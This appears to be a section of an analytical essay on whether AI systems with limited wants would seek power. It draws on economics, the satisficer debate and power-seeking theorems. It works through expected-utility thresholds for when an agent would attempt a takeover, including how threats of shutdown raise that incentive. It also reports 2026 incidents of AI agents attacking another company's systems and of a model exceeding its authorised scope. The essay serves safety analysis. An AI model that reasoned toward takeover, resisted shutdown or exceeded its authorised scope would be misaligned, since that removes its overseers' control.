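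The same commenter also gives reasons for doubt. People have conflicting wishes, and they may prefer to avoid trouble now or keep a comforting belief. An AI that respected those wishes could serve its user faithfully and still produce a result the user would hate, while one that overrode them might make a wiser decision but give the user less control over it.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that society could drift away from human interests even if every AI system did what its operator specified. The battery company's AI might warn its managers that a rival was about to undercut them and recommend cutting staff. That would be good advice for the company, but if every other battery maker got the same advice, the combined result might be bad for nearly everyone.

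A warning would help more if people could act on it together, for instance by agreeing on a law that applied to all the companies. Better advice would probably make such agreements easier to reach, which is a real weakness in the paper's case. But people have often understood a shared problem well and still failed to agree on who should bear the burden of solving it.

AI systems that refused harmful orders would restore some of the veto that is lost when AI replaces soldiers and officials. Developers could, for example, build military AI that would not fire on civilians. But Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some governments would want AI officials because they wouldn't challenge authority out of personal conviction. A ruler given the choice might well pick a system that obeyed. Copies of one system also behave alike, so a million of them may all refuse or all comply, whereas a million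 soldiers would each decide whether to obey.

The critique also questions the assumption that handing decisions to AI would be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent and well-aligned AI could govern better. That may be true, but the handover would be much safer if people could reverse it. If the public gave up every veto and then turned out to be wrong about the AI's values, it would have no way to correct the mistake.

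### Whether owners and voters would stay in charge

Companies have legal owners, and those owners have strong reasons to keep control. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation run by AI, observes that a human owner won't naturally let an AI spend the corporation's assets on its whims. In the LessWrong discussion, another commenter asks how shareholders are supposed to lose their purchasing power. If AI ran companies well, shareholders would obviously become very rich and could spend the profits however they liked.

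One of the paper's authors replied that they knew very little about what their own shares were doing, and that many chief executives didn't seem to understand most of what went on in their companies. The commenter agreed but pointed out that modern companies still mostly work for their owners. That answer is persuasive for now, because an investor in an index fund receives dividends despite knowing almost nothing about the companies in it.

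Over a longer period, though, legal control can lose its practical effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how "formal authority could persist while effective influence disappeared". Britain's tax authority, for example, is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king sets no taxes and can't spend the money. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of English landowners, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

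Neither example shows power slipping away unnoticed. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, and his opponents executed him in 1649. The landowners' rivals were people who wanted power and organised to get it. For AI systems to displace shareholders in the same way, some of them might have to seek power too, which brings back the dangers Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The author who replied on LessWrong accepts part of this and says gradual disempowerment interests them partly because it would make an AI takeover more likely.

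The objection about owners is weakest for people who own very little. If AI made a few thousand shareholders and officials very powerful, humans would still be in charge, but a warehouse worker who was no longer needed would have lost as much bargaining power as if an AI were in charge. Fisher thinks tyranny by human leaders may be the default result of automating institutions without strengthening the checks on them. Voters could use their remaining political power to build those checks while governments still need their support. The version of the argument in which humans stay in charge is also easier to believe, because it requires only that powerful people sometimes abuse their power.

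### How much companies still need people in 2026

In early May 2026, 19.8% of American businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among businesses with at least 250 employees, the share was 37%. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% of firms expected at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that adoption had reached that level by the end of June. But in November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function, so the rise from about 9% to 19.8% overstates the growth.

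An institution that uses AI may still need people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 66% of the firms using AI used it only to help with tasks, and that 2% of firms had reduced employment because of AI. Firms that used AI in more of their functions were more likely to have done so. This correlation is expected if the argument about automation is right, but it doesn't show that wider use of AI caused the reductions.

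*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) for the consulting firm McKinsey, found much wider use of AI than the Census Bureau did. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function. The difference is probably largely due to the sample, since the Census Bureau covers all American businesses, most of which are small. Among McKinsey's respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% reported scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier.

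The same survey gives a reason to be careful with predictions. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but about half that share reported a reduction when the year was over. In 2026, 39% expected a reduction.

Software development has moved faster. Fisher, who has programmed for more than 20 years, wrote in May 2025 that AI already produced more than 80% of his code. His report covers only his own work, so it can't show how much of the work inside an AI company no longer needs people. Even an accurate company-wide figure wouldn't show whether the company could keep operating if its programmers walked out, which is what matters most for the veto.

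Employment figures could also overstate people's influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI acting alone, and that the work of those teams may not reflect human values well. An accountant who approves whatever the software proposes still counts as an employee, but is much less likely to notice the payments for dumping waste in the river.

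## Whether people and institutions stop at enough

The argument that a never-satisfied AI would be a new kind of danger assumes that people and institutions reach a point where they stop trying to get more. Examples for and against this assumption are easy to find, such as a dentist who retires at 55 with a paid-off house and another who opens a fifth clinic. Economists have looked for better evidence among New York taxi drivers because, unlike most workers, they decide each day when to go home.

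### Taxi drivers and the daily target

A driver who leases a New York cab for a 12-hour shift pays a fixed fee plus fuel, keeps the fares and can stop at any time. A driver who wants the most money for a given amount of work should work long hours on busy days, when each hour pays well, and go home early on slow ones.

Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, analyzed three sets of records covering about 1,800 shifts between 1988 and 1994. In the two larger sets, their main estimates implied that drivers who earned 10% more per hour worked roughly 9% to 13% fewer hours. This is close to what drivers would do if they aimed for a fixed daily income and quit when they reached it.

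Stopping at a daily income target costs a driver money when hourly pay varies from day to day. Suppose a driver earns $20 an hour on Monday and $40 an hour on Tuesday, and stops each day at $240. That takes 12 hours on Monday and six on Tuesday, so the driver makes $480 in 18 hours. Working nine hours each day would bring in $540 in the same 18 hours.

In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, Farber (2014) repeated the test with electronic records of every trip from 2009 to 2013. His random sample covered 8,802 drivers and just over five million shifts. By his main estimate, drivers who earned 10% more per hour worked about 6% longer.

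Part of the disagreement may come from errors in recorded hours, because researchers calculate hourly earnings by dividing a day's income by the hours worked. If a driver earns $240 in eight hours but the records show ten, the hourly pay appears to be $24 instead of $30. Such errors create a false link between low pay and long hours. Camerer and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using other drivers' earnings on the same day, but for some days they had data on few other drivers. Farber could use a separate sample of more than 8,700 drivers. Before he made this correction, his own data also showed hours falling slightly as pay rose.

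Farber's new drivers did not behave like target earners even in their first weeks, and they responded more to higher pay as they gained experience. In the second week, they worked about 3% longer when earnings were 10% higher, and by the third year they worked about 7% longer.

Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, suggest how both sides could be partly right. They note that in Farber's published results, about a third of day-shift drivers and a seventh of night-shift drivers worked less when pay rose. Using records from 2013, they examined how the timing of earnings within a shift affects when drivers stop. For a driver who has worked eight and a half hours, earning 10% more than usual over the day raises the probability of stopping by about 3%. If all the extra money comes in the last hour, the probability rises by 10%. Extra money from the first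 four hours makes little or no difference.

Thakral and Tô explain this with a target that moves during the day. They estimate that it adjusts by about 40% of a surprise in earnings within an hour and about 90% within four hours. A driver who gets an unexpected $50 would raise the day's target by about $20 after one hour and $45 after four. Tiredness could produce a similar pattern without any target. If tired drivers stop when fares are poor but continue when fares are good, the high earners still on the road will be more tired on average and closer to stopping.

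Evidence from elsewhere is mixed too. *Taxi Drivers’ Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* uses chance cancellations of bookings in Singapore and supports the idea that drivers work toward an income target. Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam (2026), in *Labor Supply among Homeless Street-Paper Sellers*, found evidence against income targets in an experiment with 109 sellers of a Stockholm street paper. A coin flip decided who would earn 50 kronor instead of 40 for each copy of the October issue sold by mobile payment. The 56 winners sold more papers than the 53 losers, whose bonus came in November. Some of the losers may have saved their effort for November, which would exaggerate the difference.

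Ekman and colleagues also applied the older taxi method to the same sellers' earlier records. This made the sellers look like target earners, largely because of the problem with dividing by hours. That is a good reason to distrust the early taxi results, but not the later ones from Singapore or from Thakral and Tô, which came from different methods.

*Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply* reports that many of the 257 bicycle-taxi drivers studied in western Kenya treat the cash they need that day as their earnings target. The work is exhausting, and the study suggests that drivers use the target to keep themselves from quitting too early. It estimates that they would earn 5% more by working a set number of hours. Such a target makes people work more than they otherwise would, which is almost the opposite of stopping because they have enough.

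Even a taxi driver who keeps strictly to a daily earnings target still wants more money. A driver who goes home after making $250 would gladly take another $250 found on the back seat. They stop because another hour of driving isn't worth the money to them that evening, and they will want another $250 tomorrow. The taxi studies therefore fit Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that people often look content because getting more is hard work.

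### Whether happiness levels off

Research on happiness addresses satiation more directly, because it looks at how money affects people once they have it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that happiness stops rising at an annual household income of about $75,000. They used more than 450,000 responses to a US survey that asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had smiled frequently.

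Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such limit. He used phone prompts to ask 33,391 working American adults how they felt at that moment, on a scale from "very bad" to "very good", typically three times a day for several weeks. Average happiness kept rising with income well beyond $200,000.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked on the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They reported both patterns in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). Among the least happy 15% to 20% of people, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then hardly at all. Among people in the middle of the happiness range, it rose steadily at all income levels, and among the happiest it rose faster above $100,000 than below. The 2010 survey had missed the continued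 rise among happier people because most people on high incomes gave nearly perfect scores, so their answers did not separate those who were contented from those who were very happy.

The people whose happiness levels off as income rises are the unhappy ones, and Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that they may have troubles money can't relieve, such as bereavement or depression. A grieving person who no longer cares about a pay rise isn't satisfied in the way a diner is after a good meal.

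The levelling off may not be real. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that Killingsworth and colleagues took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study rather than estimating it from the phone data. When he estimated the curve's shape from the data, a bent line did not fit clearly better than a straight one. Any flattening appeared above $200,000, where there were few people to measure.

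The straight line is weaker evidence that people are insatiable than it sounds. It relates happiness to the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same small amount of happiness. Median happiness was only about five points out of 100 higher at $250,000 than at $15,000, or a little over one point for each of roughly four doublings. If the pattern continued, moving from $500,000 to $1 million would add no more happiness than moving from $50,000 to $100,000, but would take ten times as much extra money. A person who valued money in this way would always prefer more, but would soon have little reason to take risks or hurt anyone for it.

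These surveys compare people at different incomes, so they can't show what would happen to one person who became richer. They also measure mood, and people pursue many things that don't improve their mood. A lawyer whose happiness levelled off years ago may still want to make partner because a rival did. So even if happiness does level off as income rises, that wouldn't show that people stop wanting more.

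### How a firm decides that it is doing well enough

Herbert Simon was describing people and organisations that can't compare every option, and he added that a satisficer's threshold changes. A firm looking for a warehouse might take the first building within 20 miles of the port that has enough space at an acceptable rent. The firm raises its standards if good buildings turn up quickly and lowers them if none do.

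Richard Cyert and James March built a theory of companies on this idea in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their account, a company has aspiration levels for things such as profit, sales and market share. When a result falls below its aspiration level, managers look for a solution, usually close to the problem, and stop when they find one that works. When results are above the aspiration level, managers control spending less tightly, so budgets grow and departments hire people they could do without. Cyert and March call this surplus spending organisational slack, and a company can cut it when times are bad.

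In the simplest version of the theory, next year's aspiration level is a weighted average of this year's aspiration level and this year's result:

next aspiration = w × current aspiration + (1 − w) × result

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and a higher w makes the aspiration level slower to change. Suppose w is 0.5 and a company starts out content with a profit of $10 million:

| Year | Aspiration ($m) | Result ($m) | Next year's aspiration ($m) |
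|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | 18 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 | 18 |

The company beats its aspiration by $4 million every year. In the fifth year, a profit of $17 million would count as a failure, although it would have pleased everyone in the first year.

The rule doesn't push the company upwards by itself, though. If profits stayed at $20 million, the aspiration level would rise to $19 million, then $19.5 million, and never pass $20 million. If profits fell to $10 million in the fifth year, the aspiration level would drop from $18 million to $14 million. The managers would learn to want less, which a maximiser never does. "Enough" keeps rising only if something else, such as a growing market or a lucky invention, keeps improving the results.

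Competition can also keep companies from stopping at enough. In Cyert and March's theory, companies compare themselves with similar companies as well as with their own past. Suppose three firms have profits of 8, 10 and 12, and each wants only to make at least the average. The average is 10, so only the first firm is dissatisfied. It finds a way to make 14, which raises the average to 12 and leaves the firm making 10 dissatisfied. If that firm reaches 15, the average rises to nearly 14, and the firm making 12 has to act. None of the three is insatiable, since each would stop if the others did, but they may never stop because each firm's improvement raises the average for the others.

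The organisational theorist Henrich Greve tested the theory on real companies. In *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change* (1998), he studied format changes at American radio stations, for instance from country music to news. He estimated each station's aspiration level from its own past audience share and its competitors' shares. Stations became less likely to change format as their audience rose, and the drop was steeper above the aspiration level than below it. In a 2003 study, he found that Japanese shipbuilders spent more on research when their profitability was below their aspiration level.

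Greve's results support Cyert and March on how firms search, but they are weaker evidence about what firms want. A station with a large audience might keep its format because any change would probably lose listeners, and a maximiser would do the same. The bend at the aspiration level is harder to explain this way, since nothing about the radio market should change at the point where a station's managers start to see it as successful.

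Retail prices give more direct evidence that firms leave profit unclaimed. A supermarket chain could earn more by raising the price of a tin of soup in towns where shoppers care little about price and lowering it where they care more. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019) found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains instead charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, and estimated that the median chain gives up $16 million of profit a year by doing so. The chains' overall price levels, however, are broadly what a profit maximiser would choose.

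These companies aren't maximising profit, at least not store by store. But the reasons DellaVigna and Gentzkow heard most often were managerial inertia and worry about the brand's image, neither of which suggests that the shareholders have as much money as they want. If software could set every price correctly at no cost and without annoying customers, most chains would presumably use it. Like the taxi drivers, the chains may look content mostly because doing better is hard.

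### What stops institutions in practice

One way to tell whether an institution was satisfied or merely blocked is to watch what happens when the obstacle goes.

Standard Oil refined about 90% of America's oil in the 1880s. By 1911, when the Supreme Court ordered its break-up into 34 companies, rivals with new oil fields had already reduced its share to roughly two-thirds. Competition and the law had limited the company's dominance, but its successors still sought to grow. Two of the largest, which had become Exxon and Mobil, merged in 1999 once regulators allowed it.

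Staff can also hold a company back. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It removed that rule in February 2025. The protest changed what Google did for several years, but the company apparently remained interested in the work.

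In 326 BC, Alexander the Great turned back because his soldiers refused to march any further into India. He was preparing to invade Arabia when he died in 323 BC, so he apparently still wanted more territory. His generals then fought one another over the empire.

Companies can outlive their leaders, but most don't last long. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp and colleagues estimated that about half of publicly traded American companies disappear within roughly a decade. Many disappear because another company buys them or merges with them, so their factories and customers often go to an owner that wants to grow.

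Organizations become harder to coordinate as they grow. If every department has to coordinate with every other, ten departments have 45 pairs to manage and 100 departments have 4,950. General Electric spent most of a century expanding into businesses ranging from jet engines to television, but by April 2024 it had split itself into three companies because its managers had decided that smaller companies would be worth more to shareholders. The difficulty of managing a large company limited how large GE should be, but it didn't limit how much profit its owners wanted.

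Some institutions have an "enough". Freedom to Marry, an American campaign for same-sex marriage, had a goal that could be finished, and it closed within a year of winning its case in the Supreme Court in 2015. The charity now called the March of Dimes had raised money to defeat polio. After the polio vaccine arrived in 1955, it turned to birth defects instead of closing.

Many business owners are content to stay small, too. *What Do Small Businesses Do?* (Hurst and Pugsley, 2011) reports that about three-quarters of new American business owners wanted a firm they could run themselves or with a few key employees, while only about a quarter wanted it to be as large as possible. But the firms that become powerful come disproportionately from that quarter, so someone who looks only at the largest companies will see mostly insatiable ones, even if they are a minority of all firms.

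The premise that institutions stop at "enough" is true of most small firms and of some organisations with a goal they can complete. It is much less clearly true of large companies and empires, which seem to have been stopped mostly by obstacles. An AI system might escape some of those obstacles more easily than others. It would not grow old, and copies of it might coordinate much more easily than GE's departments. Rivals and courts could still restrain it for as long as they were strong enough.

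### The AI companies' pauses in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise that it would pause AI development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor.

The old pledge was a rule about when to stop, and Anthropic was free to change it. The condition about competitors shows that competition had made the rule hard to keep, since a company that pauses while others carry on may lose its position without making anybody safer. Rivals limited how much Standard Oil could get, but they can also make a company try harder to get more.

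OpenAI has temporarily stopped some of its training. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models, after its agents had attacked another company's systems during a test. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account, says that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

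OpenAI's condition for ending its September pause concerned its safeguards, not whether it had enough, and it was still looking for money to expand. Days after the pause, Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*, described plans to raise at least $30 billion. The $1.4 trillion target compares with the $852 billion at which investors had valued the company in March. An aspiration level that rises this quickly gives a company little reason to stop.

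It is harder to tell whether outside pressure caused the pauses. OpenAI announced them as its own decisions, but it had reason to worry about regulators. Axios (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies had begun before OpenAI disclosed what caused the August pause. Lawsuits and lost customers would also have been expensive.

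OpenAI's decision to shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of self-restraint. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The company found this fault in its own tests, before outsiders could complain. But releasing the model would soon have exposed the fault publicly, so a company that cared only about its reputation might have shelved it too.

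Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 12 September that the industry slow down together. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls for outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

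Amodei's proposal makes sense for a company that would like to slow down but fears being the only one. Suppose two companies each value slowing together at 8, racing each other at 5, and slowing alone at 2. If racing while the other slows is worth 7, an agreement to slow down can hold without enforcement, because each company prefers 8 to 7 as long as it trusts the other. If it is worth 9, each has a reason to cheat, and they would need a government or another outsider to enforce the agreement. A company with its own "enough" would not need to know which case it was in, because it would stop whatever the other did.

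## Whether limited wants remove the reason to seek power

An agent that has enough paperclips could still have a reason to keep acquiring things if it isn't sure that it has them or worries that somebody will take them away. The third premise of the case for a new kind of danger is that an agent with no "enough" has reason to take everything it can reach, which doesn't imply that an agent with an "enough" has no such reason. How much difference limited wants make depends on what the agent still has to gain and what it could lose by trying to get it.

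### How long an agent keeps checking

An agent stops checking, as in the earlier testing example, once another check would take away more expected utility than it adds. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if it has ten good paperclips and 0 if it doesn't, it is 99% sure that it has them, and each check halves its doubt. The first four checks would add 0.005, 0.0025, 0.00125 and 0.000625 to its expected utility. If the effort of each check lowers its utility by 0.001, the agent makes three checks and stops.

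Lowering the penalty for each check adds surprisingly few checks. Reducing it from 0.0001 to 0.000001 raises the number of checks the agent makes from six to 13. The agent goes on checking forever only if there is no penalty.

The number of checks is a poor measure of the harm they do, though. Recounting ten paperclips thirteen times hurts nobody, but a single check could hurt people if it needed a new power station. If the agent can take the land for the station from people who are unable to resist, those people may lose their homes while the agent gives up almost nothing.

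The agent's doubt also limits how much it could gain from drastic action. After three checks it is 99.875% sure of its paperclips, so even a perfect inspection system covering the whole planet could add no more than 0.00125 to its expected utility. Building that system would make sense only if the agent expected to lose less than that by building it. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has far more to gain from taking over the planet, and could accept much larger losses to do so.

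### Whether a satisficer would turn itself into a maximiser

A satisficer that aims for nine expected paperclips meets its threshold once it is 90% sure of ten, so it doesn't need to keep checking. But Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer is likely to be as dangerous as a maximiser.

A satisficer that can rewrite its own code and hasn't yet reached its threshold could work out a complicated plan for making paperclips, or it could turn itself into a maximiser and leave the planning to that. A maximiser with the same utility function should do at least as well on average, because it always takes the option with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. (Armstrong makes an exception for cases where others punish an agent for being a maximiser.) So if the satisficer could reach its threshold, a maximiser could too, and rewriting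 itself may be the easier route. Nothing in the satisficer's goal rules out the maximiser then making a trillion paperclips, since a trillion also meets the threshold.

One commenter gives an example in which a satisficer can succeed only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected nine paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can turn down to get ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine, because nine is enough for her, so her expected number is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. She therefore turns herself into a maximiser before the toss, because she would then hold out for the ten and her expected number would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

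Sally has this problem partly because she reapplies her threshold at every step. If she could decide before the toss to refuse the nine and then stick to that decision, she would reach an expected nine without rewriting anything. Armstrong takes this to mean that a satisficer able to choose whole strategies would often behave like a maximiser. Another commenter points out that the two would still differ whenever several strategies met the threshold, because the satisficer would have no reason to choose the highest.

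The more important reply is that the argument works for only some definitions of a satisficer. It works for Sally, who checks whether the expected number of paperclips reaches nine, but not for an agent that caps every outcome at nine before taking the average. On the game show, that agent's expected utility would be 8.5 whether or not it rewrote itself, so it would gain nothing by becoming a maximiser. Armstrong answers that this agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function. He and the commenter who raised the point eventually agreed that their dispute was about words.

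The difference between a threshold and limited wants still matters for safety. Sally always prefers more paperclips, and her threshold is only a rule about when to accept an offer. If she drops the rule, she could use a continent's worth of steel. An agent with capped utility has no use for a tenth paperclip, however often it rewrites its planning, as long as it keeps the same utility function. Armstrong's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a threshold attached to unlimited wants, but a much weaker one to distrust limited wants.

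An agent with capped utility can still reach its goal in a dangerous way. Another commenter notes that a simple way to get enough of something is often to build a second machine that gathers as much as it can. That machine may continue after the first agent has its nine paperclips, and the first agent would have no reason to stop it, since extra paperclips don't lower its utility.

### When a takeover is worth attempting

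Someone else in that discussion suggests that a satisficer might not want to take over the world, because the attempt would provoke opposition and could end in defeat. A short calculation shows when this risk would deter an agent.

Suppose a successful takeover has utility 1 for the agent and a failed one has utility 0, because people would switch the agent off after a failure. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and u the utility the agent expects if it doesn't try. An attempt has higher expected utility than not trying only if p is greater than u. In the earlier example of an AI system that could get 90% of what it wanted by ordinary work, u is 0.9.

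If an agent values resources in direct proportion to how many it has, and it has a millionth of the total, its u is 0.000001. It should then attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success is better than one in a million. An agent that already has nearly everything it wants might have a u of 0.99, so it should try only if its chance is better than 99%.

The agent that is 99% sure of its ten paperclips is in that second position. Even if seizing every factory on Earth would remove all its doubt, the attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 99%. If three ordinary checks made the agent 99.875% sure, that chance would have to be above 99.875%. Easy and harmless ways of becoming more certain therefore make a takeover less attractive.

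Limited wants give little protection against an agent that is almost sure to win. With a 99.9% chance of success, both the agent with a millionth of all resources and the nearly satisfied one should attempt a takeover. The difference between them matters most while a takeover could easily fail, and it would shrink if AI systems became so capable that people could hardly resist them.

People can also make a nearly satisfied agent more dangerous by threatening it. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that people will shut it down before it finishes its work, leaving it with nothing. Its u falls from 0.99 to about 0.69, so a takeover with a 70% chance of success becomes worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore be right that an agent with modest wants might still see people as a threat. Paying AI systems to cooperate would have the opposite effect, because it would raise what they expect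 to get without a takeover.

### When one insatiable want is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a single insatiable want makes an agent's whole set of wants insatiable. To see how much this matters, suppose an agent's maximum utility is 1, with 0.9 coming from wants that a few resources fully satisfy and the other 0.1 in proportion to its share of all resources. If it has a millionth of all resources, its utility is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.000001, or 0.9000001.

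This agent would always prefer more, so its preferences are insatiable. But if it would lose everything in a failed takeover, it should try only if its chance of success is better than about 90%. Its other wants give it a much stronger reason not to risk what it has than its one insatiable want gives it to take over the world.

The result is very different when failure costs less. If a failed attempt leaves the agent with utility f, an attempt pays when p is greater than (u − f)/(1 − f). The table shows the chance of success that each agent would need:

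| Agent | Failure costs everything | Failure costs half of u | Failure costs 1% of u | Failure costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values resources in proportion, has a millionth | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 100 million | Any chance |
| Wants 90% satiable, 10% not | 90% | 82% | 8% | Any chance |
| Nearly satisfied (u = 0.99) | 99% | 98% | 50% | Any chance |

If an agent loses nothing by failing and the attempt uses no resources, all three agents should try, however poor their chances. In that case, one insatiable want is enough to motivate a takeover, but it isn't necessary, because even the nearly satisfied agent has 0.01 to gain. As the losses from failure grow, the differences between the agents become enormous.

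An AI system might also gather power in small steps, such as by buying one data centre after another. Suppose it could double its share of resources from one millionth to two millionths, at some risk of losing everything. The agent that values resources in proportion should accept any risk below 50%. The agent with wants that are 90% satiable would gain only 0.0000001 in value, so it should refuse any risk above about one in nine million. It would still take whatever it could get safely, which might include much that belongs to people who can't defend it.

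However, the 90% figure in this example limits how much the insatiable want can contribute. Without such a limit, even a want that adds little per unit can end up providing most of the AI's utility. In the earlier example of an AI with two satiable wants and one insatiable one, each unit used on the third want added only a thousandth as much utility as a unit used on the other two. But with a million units, the AI would get almost 1,000 points from the third want, compared with 20 from the other two together. If it has just enough to satisfy the first two, it has about 2% of the utility it could have, and a takeover is worth trying at any chance of success above 2%.

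Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is therefore strongest if the value an AI gets from its insatiable want keeps growing in proportion to its resources, and if there is a galaxy of resources to take. If the value levels off, as it does for the agent whose utility is n/(n+1), the agent has much less reason to gamble once it has a fair amount. The preferences are insatiable in both cases, so knowing that an AI always wants more isn't enough to tell how dangerous it would be.

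### How much an agent would have to care about people

The agents considered so far don't care what a takeover would do to people. If an agent dislikes harming people, a successful takeover is worth less to it, say 1 − d instead of 1. When d is at least as large as 1 − u, a takeover isn't worth attempting even if success is certain.

A d of 0.01 is enough for the nearly satisfied agent. The agent whose wants are 90% satiable needs a d of about 0.1, and the one that values resources in proportion to their quantity needs 0.999999. An agent with little left to gain can therefore be safe if it cares slightly about people, while one that could gain almost everything would have to care about them nearly as much as about all the resources in the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would care about us even a little. If they are wrong, limited wants could determine whether a small concern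 is enough to protect us.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved a related theorem in 2015, which Thorstad explains in his earlier paper on power-seeking. Their model divides the universe into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of what it values in each. Suppose the state of one region can change the agent's utility by at most c. If the agent can gain more than c elsewhere by extracting resources from that region, its best plan is to extract them. For example, if c is 0.05, an agent that could gain 0.1 elsewhere would extract the resources, but an agent that could gain only 0.01 wouldn't if doing so destroyed all the value it saw in the region.

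Thorstad finds the result plausible but unsurprising. He compares it to his own treatment of coffee beans, which he cares little about and grinds to powder every morning. The theorem doesn't establish how much an AI would care about the region where people live, and he thinks the AI's designers would naturally try to make it care a great deal. He also suggests bounding the agent's utility so that it has less to gain by taking from one region to benefit another.

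A limit on what an AI wants reduces its reason to seek power only if the AI is already close to that limit. An AI that would be content with one galaxy has bounded utility, but if it now has a single data centre, it has almost as much to gain as an AI with no limit. The theorem also assumes that people would not defend their region, so it covers only the case in which the AI can take it safely.

### Counting the outcomes an agent could reach

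These calculations all assume that somebody knows what the agent values. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what agents would tend to do across many possible values. It defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Roughly, this is the best result the agent could get for each goal, averaged over many different goals.

Imagine an agent at a fork in the road. If it goes left, it shuts down permanently. If it goes right, it can choose between three other end states, and it will stay in whichever one it picks. If each of the four end states has a random value between 0 and 1, then on average shutdown is worth 0.5 and the best of the other three is worth 0.75, so going right gives the agent more power.

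Any of the four end states is equally likely to be the best. A maximiser therefore goes right three times in four.

The theorems cover every way of assigning any given list of values to the end states, so they don't require the values to be drawn at random. For example, the values 10, 5, 2 and 0 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, and the agent then goes left. In each of those six, swapping shutdown's value with that of any of the three end states on the right gives an arrangement in which the agent goes right. These swaps produce 18 different arrangements, so the agent goes right in 18 of the 24 and left in six.

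Turner and colleagues proved that, under some conditions on the environment, when one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, the larger set is better under at least as many arrangements of values over outcomes as the smaller set is. Shutdown is often a single state that an agent can't leave, so under most arrangements the agent does best by avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, where running into a ghost ends the game, staying alive is better under most arrangements, even if the values ignore the game's own scoring.

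*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) added a minimum ratio. If swaps can redirect the agent from the smaller set to the larger one in n different ways, at least n times as many arrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The paper also showed that the agent doesn't have to be a maximiser. It only has to be retargetable, meaning that changing what it values can redirect its choice in this way. This covers any method of choosing that depends only on the expected utility of the outcomes.

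### What a satisficer does at the fork

A satisficer that chooses at random among acceptable end states goes right just as often as the maximiser. If it accepts any end state worth at least 5, two of the four are acceptable. Shutdown is one of them half the time, and the satisficer then picks it half the time, so it shuts down in one case in four. If its threshold were 2, three end states would be acceptable. Shutdown would be one of them three-quarters of the time, and the satisficer would then pick it a third of the time, so it would still shut down in one case in four.

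Limited wants seem to make no difference here because the satisficer chooses at random. If it chose shutdown whenever shutdown was acceptable, it would shut down half the time with a threshold of 5, three-quarters of the time with a threshold of 2, and always with a threshold of 0. An easily satisfied agent can therefore be much safer than a maximiser if it has some reason to prefer shutdown when shutdown is acceptable.

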